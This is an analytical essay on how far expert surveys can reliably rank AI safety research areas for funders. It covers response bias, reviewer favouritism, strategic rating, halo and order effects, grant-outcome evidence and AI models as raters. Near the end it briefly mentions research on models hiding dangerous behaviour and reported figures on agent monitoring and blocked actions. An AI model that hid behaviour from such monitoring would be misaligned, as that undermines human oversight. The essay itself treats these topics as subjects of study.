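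These intervals would also help organisers decide whom to invite next. A fourth rating reduces an area's standard error by 13%, while a 17th reduces it by only 3%. Reminders should therefore go first to specialists in the areas with the fewest ratings, especially areas that could still plausibly reach the top of the list.

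## Which biases are known, and how large are they?

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not bias, which is an error that pushes many raters in the same direction. A bias matters for a ranking only if it affects some areas more than others, so agreement bias, which raises most scores by similar amounts, has little effect on the order.

The best-measured biases are in who answers surveys of AI researchers and in how grant reviewers treat work close to their own. We can use the published IAPS results to calculate how far strategic answers, halo effects and fashion could have moved the ranking, but not how far they did.

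### Who answers

About 90% of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited did not reply. The resulting error in an area's mean score is

error = share who did not answer × (respondents' mean − mean the others would have given).

Suppose the people who reply to a survey rate an area half a point higher than those who didn't reply would have. With a 10% response rate, the mean is 0.45 points too high. If the response rate rose to 30% and the gap stayed the same, the error would fall to 0.35 points. Inviting twice as many people at the same 10% response rate would leave it at 0.45. Yoshida and colleagues warn organisers of CHNRI exercises about this bias and recommend reminders over extra invitations. They worry that people who know the organisers may be more likely to reply and to share the organisers' views.

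Low response rates are common. Yoshida and colleagues report that about 35% of invitees scored ideas across the first 50 CHNRI exercises, but that only 45 of 200 did so in an exercise on childhood pneumonia, even though the World Health Organization sent the invitations. Of invited AI researchers, 15% answered the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and 10% answered Field's survey.

Organisers cannot observe what non-respondents think, but they can look up who the non-respondents are. Three teams have done this for large surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2023 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey, and *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) covers a survey of researchers' immigration preferences.

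| Survey | Non-respondents checked | Who was less likely to answer |
|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 399 | Highly cited researchers, those with more years in the field, women |
| *Skilled and Mobile* | 446 | Researchers with a stronger publication record, those outside academia |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 589 | Industry researchers, women, those with at least 1,000 citations |

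All three surveys under-represented the most cited researchers, and the two later ones also under-represented industry researchers. In 2023, industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

This kind of imbalance probably does limited damage. If 30% of invitees worked in industry, they would make up about 18% of respondents. Even if they rated an area one point lower than everyone else did, the area's mean would be only 0.12 points too high. Grace and colleagues also found that most demographic factors had little connection with people's forecasts, though researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did.

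Organisers can correct a known imbalance by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. But with 53 respondents spread over 105 areas, many areas would have one industry rater or none, and weighting would magnify a single person's opinion.

Differences in opinion are more worrying than differences in job or gender, because a sceptic may refuse to take part. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a survey from about 2012, quotes one invitee: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The organisers picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, but only three did. Their forecasts did not suggest that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three people are far too few to settle the question.

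Grace and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate their survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to rate it higher, so a survey that attracted mainly such people would have produced higher estimates.

An audience survey at Harvard gives an idea of how much self-selected respondents can differ from others. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a median probability of 40% to 60% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the audience was a different population, the wording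 differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

### How recruitment shapes the panel

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written an area's key papers. Someone who gave up on interpretability because it seemed hopeless is unlikely to have written one, so this method probably raises scores. It would distort the ranking if sceptics leave some areas but keep publishing in others. Any increase was not large enough to prevent very low scores for deep learning theory. Organisers could also invite researchers who have left an area or published criticism of it, but would have to find them by hand.

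Saeri and colleagues also let participants nominate colleagues, a method called snowball sampling. It reaches people whom the organisers would not have found, but colleagues often think alike. If answers within a circle of 20 colleagues have a correlation of 0.1, they contain only as much information as

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 7

independent answers. Field's survey has a similar weakness, because most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

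Some members of the Delphi panel nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these members may be more worried about AI than experts in general. The team could test this by comparing the 163 members it had invited, directly or through a colleague, with the other 109. Recording how each person joined takes almost no effort.

The name of a survey can also attract some people and put off others. IAPS respondents saw the title "AI Assurance and Reliability Research Priorities Survey", which may have appealed more to an engineer who tests software than to a philosopher who studies whether AI will seek power. O'Brien and colleagues used only one title, so their data cannot show whether it mattered. Even if they had sent two titles to random halves of the 515 invitees, they could have reliably detected only a large difference in response rates, such as 6% against 14%.

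Organisers of general surveys can avoid the problem with a vague invitation, as Grace and colleagues did when they described their topic only as "the future of AI progress". The invitation to a survey of 105 specialised areas cannot be as vague, because specialists need to know that their knowledge is relevant.

The evidence for payment is better. Grace and colleagues offered one pilot group $50 and another nothing, and the paid group's response rate was so much higher that they decided to pay everyone. At that rate, 153 respondents, enough for about 15 ratings of each IAPS area, would cost $7,650, which a foundation about to spend $10 million can easily afford. But payment doesn't guarantee a good response. Only 6.2% of the AI researchers who received the email for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) took part. The team had offered them about $50 and did not reveal the specific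 topic in advance.

### Do experts favour their own field?

Many respondents to the IAPS survey had a personal stake in the areas they rated. O'Brien and colleagues could have checked for favouritism while keeping the survey anonymous by asking respondents which areas they worked in. But their form asked only for a primary field, with options as broad as "Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence".

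*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers of medical research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) favoured proposals close to their own work. But *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that medical grant reviewers at a medical school gave such proposals lower scores.

Li studied NIH committees that know who the applicants are and discuss the stronger applications before scoring them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good researchers are cited more, so simply comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would not separate favouritism from quality.

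To avoid this, Li used the fact that each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. If applicants with more permanent related reviewers did better, differences in applicant quality were unlikely to be the reason.

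A 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers almost 100,000 funding applications. Each additional related permanent member of the review committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to 20.6%. An increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would have had the same effect.

The related reviewers were also better judges. Li matched applications, including rejected ones, to papers that the applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have influenced them, and used the papers' citations to measure the applications' quality. By her measure, committees were over 50% better at recognising quality when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Treating these applicants as if they had no related reviewers would have reduced the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. Li is more cautious in the published abstract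 than in the draft, claiming only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers at a medical school, some of whom had never published on the proposals' disease area. Evaluators worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. The team measured the distance between evaluator and proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers.

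The closest evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, after the team corrected for proposal quality and evaluator leniency. That is about half a standard deviation of the remaining variation in scores. A ranking based only on the closest evaluators differed from the ranking based on everyone's scores by an average of 32 places out of 150, whereas two random orders would differ by about 50. Some of the 32-place difference must be noise, since the ranking from the closest evaluators used fewer scores.

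Boudreau and colleagues think specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws. Rivalry could also explain the harshness, but its effect should have been strongest for proposals that were both very novel and very close to the reviewer's own field, and the team found no such pattern. The CHNRI exercises provide some support for the first explanation, because researchers and health programme managers were each more sceptical about the part they knew best. Researchers were less optimistic than managers about whether a study could answer its question, but more optimistic about whether health services could deliver the result.

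### What the conflict means for a survey

Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and could argue for them in a meeting, so she may have detected loyalty to people as well as to subjects. Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names and held no meeting, and they list both differences as possible reasons why their results conflict with Li's.

IAPS respondents worked alone, like the evaluators in the experiment, but they judged whole fields from descriptions of a sentence or two, which contain no experimental design to find flaws in. They also had more to gain than a reviewer who scores a stranger's proposal, because more funding for their field could mean more for them. I expect specialists to overrate their field's importance. Their bias on tractability is harder to predict, because they know the obstacles best.

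The experiment assigned proposals at random, so enthusiasm for a topic could not influence who scored it. IAPS respondents chose their own categories, and people who think a field is worthless rarely volunteer to spend ten minutes rating it. Neither study therefore shows the direction of the bias when experts choose what to rate.

The size of the effect in the experiment is still a useful guide. The effect was 0.86 points out of 10, which corresponds to about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Adding 0.4 to both scores for the foundations of interpretability would move that area from 55th to 32nd in the IAPS ranking.

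If specialists in every area added the same 0.4, areas rated only by specialists would gain most. An area with four raters, all specialists, would gain the full 0.4, while an area with 16 raters, four of them specialists, would gain 0.1. Small areas, including several near the top of the IAPS ranking, would therefore benefit most from favouritism and lose most from harshness.

For each area, organisers should ask respondents whether they work in it or receive funding for it, which takes a few seconds. They should still include specialists, because both studies suggest that specialists are the more discerning judges. Organisers should not publish individual answers to this question, because in areas with only three raters they could reveal who someone is.

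If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 546 assessments, half of them by insiders, would be enough to estimate the average difference between insiders and outsiders to within about 0.2 points, but not the difference for each area separately. Organisers could get outsiders' ratings by asking everyone to rate one neighbouring category as well as their own, which would take each person another ten minutes.

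### Answers aimed at funders

Respondents to the IAPS survey read on its opening page that their answers would "help inform future funding priorities". This gives busy people a reason to take part, but also a reason to exaggerate. A respondent who considers their own area a 4 can rate it a 5 and a competing area a 1.

This could work very well with few raters. Pluralistic value alignment ranked 19th, with four raters and a mean of 4.00 on both questions. Suppose one of the four honestly gave it a 4 on both questions.

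| One rater's answers | Rank with 4 raters | Rank with 16 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (honest) | 19 | 19 |
| 5 and 5 (promoting it) | 9= | 19 |
| 1 and 1 (sinking it) | 61 | 31 |

Respondents can shift a ranking more by underrating a competing priority than by overrating their favourite, because a rating of 4 on a 1-to-5 scale can rise by only one point but can fall by three.

It is unknown whether anyone did this, because a strategic 5 looks the same as a sincere 5 in the published scores. Each respondent also had only a weak incentive to do it, since they could not know whether funders would read the survey or whether a higher rank would lead to a grant.

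Yoshida and colleagues face the same issue in health research, where organisers often invite the most productive researchers, who are also likely to win many of the resulting grants. They see both a benefit and a risk in this, and recommend a group large enough that no individual can have much effect. A large group limits the effect of one person's exaggeration, but doesn't help if a whole field exaggerates. They also want everyone who scores a criterion to score every idea on it, so that people cannot score only their favourites, but the IAPS list was too long for that.

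An easier option is to use medians, which one extreme answer barely changes, but medians produce many ties. Organisers could also measure the effect by randomly assigning half of respondents to see an opening page that emphasises funding and the other half to see one that emphasises advancing the science. Both pages would have to be true, and some people in the second group would guess the purpose anyway.

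### Two questions on one page

IAPS respondents rated importance and tractability together, on the same scale. This increases the risk of a halo effect, in which a general impression of an area influences both ratings. A respondent may rate an area as tractable mainly because they consider it important.

The halo effect's influence on the ranking depends on its form. If people raise both scores for areas they like, the promise score counts their enthusiasm twice. If they instead pull the two scores towards each other, the ranking barely changes. For example, an area that deserves 4.5 for importance and 3.0 for tractability has a promise score of 13.5. If each score moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they become 4.13 and 3.38, and the promise score rises only to 13.9. But the gap between importance and tractability halves, so a funder looking for important problems that need a larger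 investment could overlook this one.

The correlation of about 0.5 between importance and tractability scores across IAPS areas is consistent with a halo effect, but important areas may actually be more tractable, perhaps because they attract better researchers. Respondents were able to separate the two questions, since they rated access control very differently on each.

Organisers could ask respondents to rate the importance of every area in a category, and then the tractability of every area. Respondents would have to look at each description twice. Organisers could give this layout to a random half of respondents to test whether it changes the ratings.

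### The order of the areas

The first area on a list can become the standard for those that follow, and people may answer later questions with less care. The IAPS survey listed areas in random order, which turns these effects from a bias into noise that only more raters can reduce. For example, in a category of five areas with three raters, a given area has a 10% chance of coming first for at least two of them.

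A better method is to have the survey software balance the order, so that each area appears in each position about equally often. The only extra work is the programming.

Some people also drop out of long surveys. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers took a median of 30 minutes, and about 14% of those who started did not finish. The team randomised the order of the four main blocks of questions, so the missing answers were not all on the same topic.

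### Fashionable topics

People find it easier to see the importance of a subject they have recently read about. Saeri and colleagues suspect a similar bias in their own study, because experts can picture a catastrophic cyberattack more readily than a gradual change in society. These biases would raise the scores of much-discussed and vivid risks.

The closest measurement among these studies concerns novelty. Boudreau and colleagues counted how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Going from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a drop of about 2.7 points out of 10, a much larger difference than the evaluator's expertise made. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty was associated with higher scores. The team could not assign novelty at random, so very novel proposals may have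 scored lower because they really were worse on average.

If AI safety experts react the same way, a survey will undervalue unfamiliar approaches even when its list includes them. Recruiting more people would not help, because they would have read the same papers. Organisers could publish the number of recent papers on each area next to its score, which would take a few days of searching. Readers could then see whether the most-published areas mostly score highest, though researchers may also publish more on a topic because it is important.

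### Following the group

In a Delphi study, people may change their answers because others gave good reasons, or merely because they were in a minority. Saeri and colleagues showed their panel histograms of the group's ratings as well as members' anonymous comments, so answers could change for either reason. They also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option. This works against conformity.

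If people on both sides move towards the middle, the mean stays about the same. Conformity therefore threatens claims of consensus more than it threatens a ranking based on means.

People who leave the panel can have the same effect. Of the 272 panel members, 58 did not complete all three rounds. In an extreme case, if 82 members had held a minority view and all 58 who left were among them, the minority would have shrunk from 30% to 11% without anyone changing their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

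To separate persuasion from conformity, survey organizers could show a random third of the panel the comments without the histograms, but those panelists would not learn how unusual their own views are.

### Experts and extreme outcomes

Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) do. They add that panel members rated only risks within their own expertise, which may especially worry them. The researchers still chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that most forecasters lack.

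The difference does not show which group is right. Any overstatement by specialists would distort a ranking only if it were greater for some risks than for others. This could easily happen, because the panel disagreed most about risks with no historical precedent, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, while cybercrime has a record people can consult.

Suppose the panel's estimate was one and a half times too high for dangerous capabilities but accurate for false information. Correcting the error would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 14.3%, close to the 12.8% for false information. Organisers could ask a few skilled forecasters to assess a handful of the same risks, after a briefing from specialists on both sides of each disagreement. This would take the forecasters several hours, so it makes sense only for risks near the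 top of the list.

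## Do expert ratings predict which research proves valuable?

A survey that avoided every known bias and included every expert in the field could still rank the areas wrongly, because experts can all agree on a wrong answer. In the CHNRI accuracy experiments, asking more students to guess the distance to Sirius would probably not have brought their median guess much closer to the true distance.

### What a fair test would need

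Checking whether a ranking was right requires a measure of how valuable the research proved to be, and AI safety has no good one. If research prevents a catastrophe, the result looks the same as if there had been no danger. Citations are easy to count, but they measure attention from other researchers. A valuable method for protecting model weights that one company quietly adopts could get few citations.

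To judge the ratings, we also need to estimate what the money would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to each of the ten highest-ranked areas, and five years later they have produced more useful results than the other 66. Ten areas chosen at random might have done the same, because funding pays for more research in any area. The foundation would learn more if it also funded a few lower-ranked areas.

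Tractability ratings are easier to check than importance ratings, because respondents were forecasting measurable progress within two years. The IAPS form included a question about which indicators would best show progress in each area. If O'Brien and colleagues published the most common answers, anyone could use them in 2027 to check how much progress each area had made. The check would have to account for funding, since the forecasts assumed an extra $10 million that many areas may never have received.

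### Grant scores and later results

The largest tests of expert ratings come from medical research. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tracked more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the resulting publications, citations and patents. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. This relationship held after controlling for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so reviewers had noticed something beyond what was on the applicant's CV. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a grant was also 14% less likely to lead to a patent for each ten-point drop in score.

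Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH by then seldom funded grants with worse scores. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

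These results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of better score went with about 9.6 more citations on average, so a ten-point gap comes to 96 citations, which is large relative to the median of 128 per grant. But citations for grants with the same score had a standard deviation of about 600, so a ten-point gap barely helps predict which of two grants will be cited more. A foundation that picks five research areas therefore cannot count on the small average advantage that can benefit an agency funding thousands of grants.

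Some of the average advantage may not reflect good judgement either. Fang and colleagues point out that citation rates rose over the years while the NIH became stricter about scores, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. The NIH also funded some grants with worse scores as exceptions, often with reduced budgets.

Both analyses cover only funded grants. Reviewers may be much better at telling sound proposals from bad ones than at ranking the sound ones, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can recognise serious flaws. Experts in an AI safety survey have the harder task, because the organisers have usually removed the weakest ideas before anyone rates the list.

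Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. A foundation could also use a lottery to choose among areas whose scores are too close to separate. The areas that lost the draw would form a fair comparison group, so in a few years the foundation would have some evidence of what its money had achieved.

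### How far reviewers agree

Experts don't have to agree to be useful, but disagreement limits how accurate their scores can be. Statisticians call the share of variation in scores that is not noise their reliability, and

highest possible correlation with true value = √reliability.

*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites two large studies of agreement between grant reviewers. Intraclass correlations, a common measure of reliability, ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and from 0.38 to 0.55 for six research fields at the Austrian Science Fund. Scores with a reliability of 0.18 can correlate at most 0.42 with the true value of the research, and the maximum rises to 0.74 for a reliability of 0.55.

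For the IAPS scores, the same formula gives ceilings of about 0.76 for importance and 0.46 for tractability, if noise makes up about two-fifths of the variation in mean importance and almost four-fifths in mean tractability. These ceilings would apply even if the whole population of experts were right about every area, because the survey sampled only a few of them.

Agreement also depends on the quality of the applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of this gap arises because the funding cutoff falls between "excellent" and "good". Two reviewers who rate a weak application "fair" and "deficient" both reject it, while two who rate a strong one "excellent" and "good" disagree about funding it. A funder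 who sets a cutoff near the top of a ranking has the same problem.

Reviewers in some grant programmes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications for these EU research grants. They agreed even before meeting to discuss the proposals, which may be partly because the applications were of a high standard. The paper also cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable. This is a reason for caution about Delphi studies, because a panel can reach a consensus that a second panel would not share.

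Choosing reviewers differently would probably not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other had mostly small effects. Some disagreement is also worth having. As *Registered report protocol* points out, no reviewer can have a complete overview of a field, so people with different knowledge should sometimes reach different conclusions.

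### Ratings before and after the research

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the closest experiment to a test of AI research priorities. Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out 43 research ideas about language models that experts had already rated. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated the other 24. Six of the 43 were about safety.

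Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, with four or five assigned to each, without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
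|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers rated the AI-generated ideas above the human ones on every measure before anyone had tried them. After the ideas were carried out, the human ideas rated higher on every measure, though with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

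The averages for human ideas hardly moved, apart from the overall score, but this could have happened even if reviewers couldn't tell which human ideas would work, because gains for some ideas could have cancelled out losses for others. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score beforehand was, in most cases, only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Noise in both sets of scores must have weakened these correlations, so the reviewers' judgement may have been somewhat better than they suggest.

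The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but thought a successful experiment would deserve publication at any conference. After seeing results, they marked projects down for small improvements, weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. The IAPS importance statement includes the same assumption of success.

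A funder can draw only limited conclusions from this. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could test them in three months, and the final scores were still opinions. A whole research area might be easier to predict than one idea, because luck evens out over dozens of projects, or harder, because the results arrive later and depend on whether AI companies use them.

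A foundation could afford to run a similar test by asking experts to rate small projects from ten areas, funding all of them, and checking whether the ratings predicted the results. At the rates that Si and colleagues paid, the completed projects and their reviews cost about $120,000 plus computing, little more than 1% of the $10 million in the IAPS question.

### AI models as raters

An AI model could rate all 105 areas in minutes, which would remove the problem of comparing scores from different people. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of language models' judgements varies greatly between tasks, so organisers need to check a model's ratings against human ones. It also reports that AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. If the same is true of research areas, AI raters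 would add to the disadvantage that unfamiliar approaches may already face with human experts.

Models are improving at some related tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But the right next step in an experiment often becomes clear within hours or days, so developers have plenty of examples to learn from. Nobody has a similarly large set of past cases for funding decisions, such as putting $10 million into one area of AI safety and nothing into another.

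Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, quotes a commenter who already considers AI systems "superhuman at forecasting" and would use them to estimate the chance of a crash in the value of AI companies. Survey organisers could ask AI systems similar questions about research, such as whether a particular test for hidden abilities will meet a stated standard by 2028. That would be a better use of a model than asking for a score from 1 to 5, because the answer can later be checked.

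Si and colleagues suggest training models on past papers with known results to estimate whether an idea will work before anyone tries it. Organisers who test such a model should use results published after its training ended, because it may have memorised earlier ones. They should also not count a model's repeated answers as extra raters. If the errors in its answers have a correlation of 0.9 between runs, 100 runs contain about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. When a company's own model rates research that could slow the company down, someone else should check the ratings.

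### How fast a ranking ages

The IAPS survey, which closed in March 2025, could not rank research on testing whether AI systems can do AI research and development (AI R&D) because too few respondents rated it. Eighteen months later, AI companies were publishing figures on the subject.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI R&D done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out,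 and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had automated each one. The exact percentage depends on a model's judgement, but such a large increase in six months is hard to dismiss.

This matters for the tractability ratings because AI labour changes what $10 million buys. Suppose AI makes some of an area's work *r* times cheaper, and that this work accounts for a share *s* of the area's costs. The same budget then buys

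1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *r*)

times as much research. If AI makes programming and analysis four times cheaper, and they account for 80% of the cost of building tests for AI models, $10 million will buy what $25 million used to. In hardware security, where researchers have to make and attack physical chips, the share might be only 20%. There, $10 million would buy what $11.8 million used to. The experts who rated these areas in early 2025 may have been right at the time and still be wrong now.

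Mathematical work could gain even more than evaluation, because computers can check many of its results. Formal verification ranked 54th in the IAPS survey, and its tractability score is one of the first that organisers should collect again.

The effect on most budgets is probably still smaller than in this example. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Researchers elsewhere may have weaker models and less computing power. Cheaper research doesn't always make a grant more valuable, either. If a project becomes so cheap that a company or a student will do it anyway, the foundation's money adds little and would be better spent on things AI cannot yet supply, such as laboratory equipment or access to sensitive data.

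A research area's importance can also change. Monitoring of LLM agents ranked fourth in the survey. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026 and found that its live monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of them. The experts were right that monitoring would become a practical concern. It is harder to say whether an extra $10 million for outside researchers is now worth more or less than in 2025, because both the need and the companies' own work have grown.

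Suppose the true values of research areas have a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. If survey scores start with a correlation of 0.76 with the true values, that correlation will fall to about 0.49 after two years. Nobody knows the real year-to-year correlation for AI safety, but organisers could estimate it by asking each respondent to rate five areas again after a week and after a year. The changes within a week would show how much of the later change was noise.

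### How funders choose

Some funders publish their lists of priorities. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas and planned to spend $40 million on them. The call closed in April 2025, a month before the IAPS ranking came out, so the published ranking cannot have influenced it.

The two lists partly agree. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, which closely match the sixth-ranked IAPS area, and evaluations of control methods, which are related to the 15th. But it also invited theoretical studies of "inductive biases", the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others. The closest IAPS area ranked second from last, based on three raters' scores. Open Philanthropy's staff may have had a better reason for including it than those raters had for rating it low, or they may have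 wanted a few long shots. The survey's question also concerned a larger sum, $10 million, whereas an equal split of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have given each area about $1.9 million.

Grantmakers often say their main difficulty is finding good projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a staff shortage had held back its grantmaking. His team also looked for opportunities it had missed and was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. A ranking of research areas does little to help a funder that is short of good projects.

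A survey is more useful to someone who creates projects. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which a funder writes a proposal for a new organisation and looks for people to found it, or designs a funding programme from scratch. The funder needs a view of which problems matter most, and a survey can give them reason to question that view or help them fill gaps in it.

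Other funders have goals that the IAPS ranking doesn't measure. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* limits grants to work that might delay or avert a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. A survey that counts any event with more than 100 deaths as severe harm is a poor guide for choosing such work. Company programmes can be narrow for practical reasons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, so it suits research on models whose weights anyone can download.

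### Comparing a ranking with what people do

A funder can look at where money and people already go instead of asking experts what they think. Each of these signals measures something different.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | What respondents believe more work would achieve | Being wrong costs them nothing |
| Grants | Where funders have put money | Depends on who applied, and omits companies' own spending |
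| Fellowship projects | What mentors want new researchers to work on | Favours work that fits into a few months |
| Former fellows' jobs | Where employers are hiring | A few large employers can dominate |
| Published papers | Where researchers have put effort | Appears late and omits confidential work |
| Computing power | Which research needs large experiments | Much safety work needs little of it |

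Public data exist for several of these. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorts the projects offered by four training programmes by research theme and describes each project as a bet on where the field should go. Unlike survey respondents, mentors commit their own time to these bets. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* follows more than 600 people who completed such programmes. It says its data could help show how many of them still work in AI safety after one, two or three years, which would be better evidence of a programme's lasting effect than a first job is.

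The signals are hard to compare because they can appear at different times. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that money and researchers' attention rarely coincide, with one often following the other by years. Funders may have overlooked an area with many papers and few grants, or they may be about to fund it.

Agreement between the signals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person may answer a survey, mentor fellows and advise a foundation. A mismatch is often more useful. If experts rate an area highly but it receives few grants, either funders have neglected it or nobody has a good project to propose. The foundation can find out which by announcing a small call for proposals in that area and seeing what arrives.
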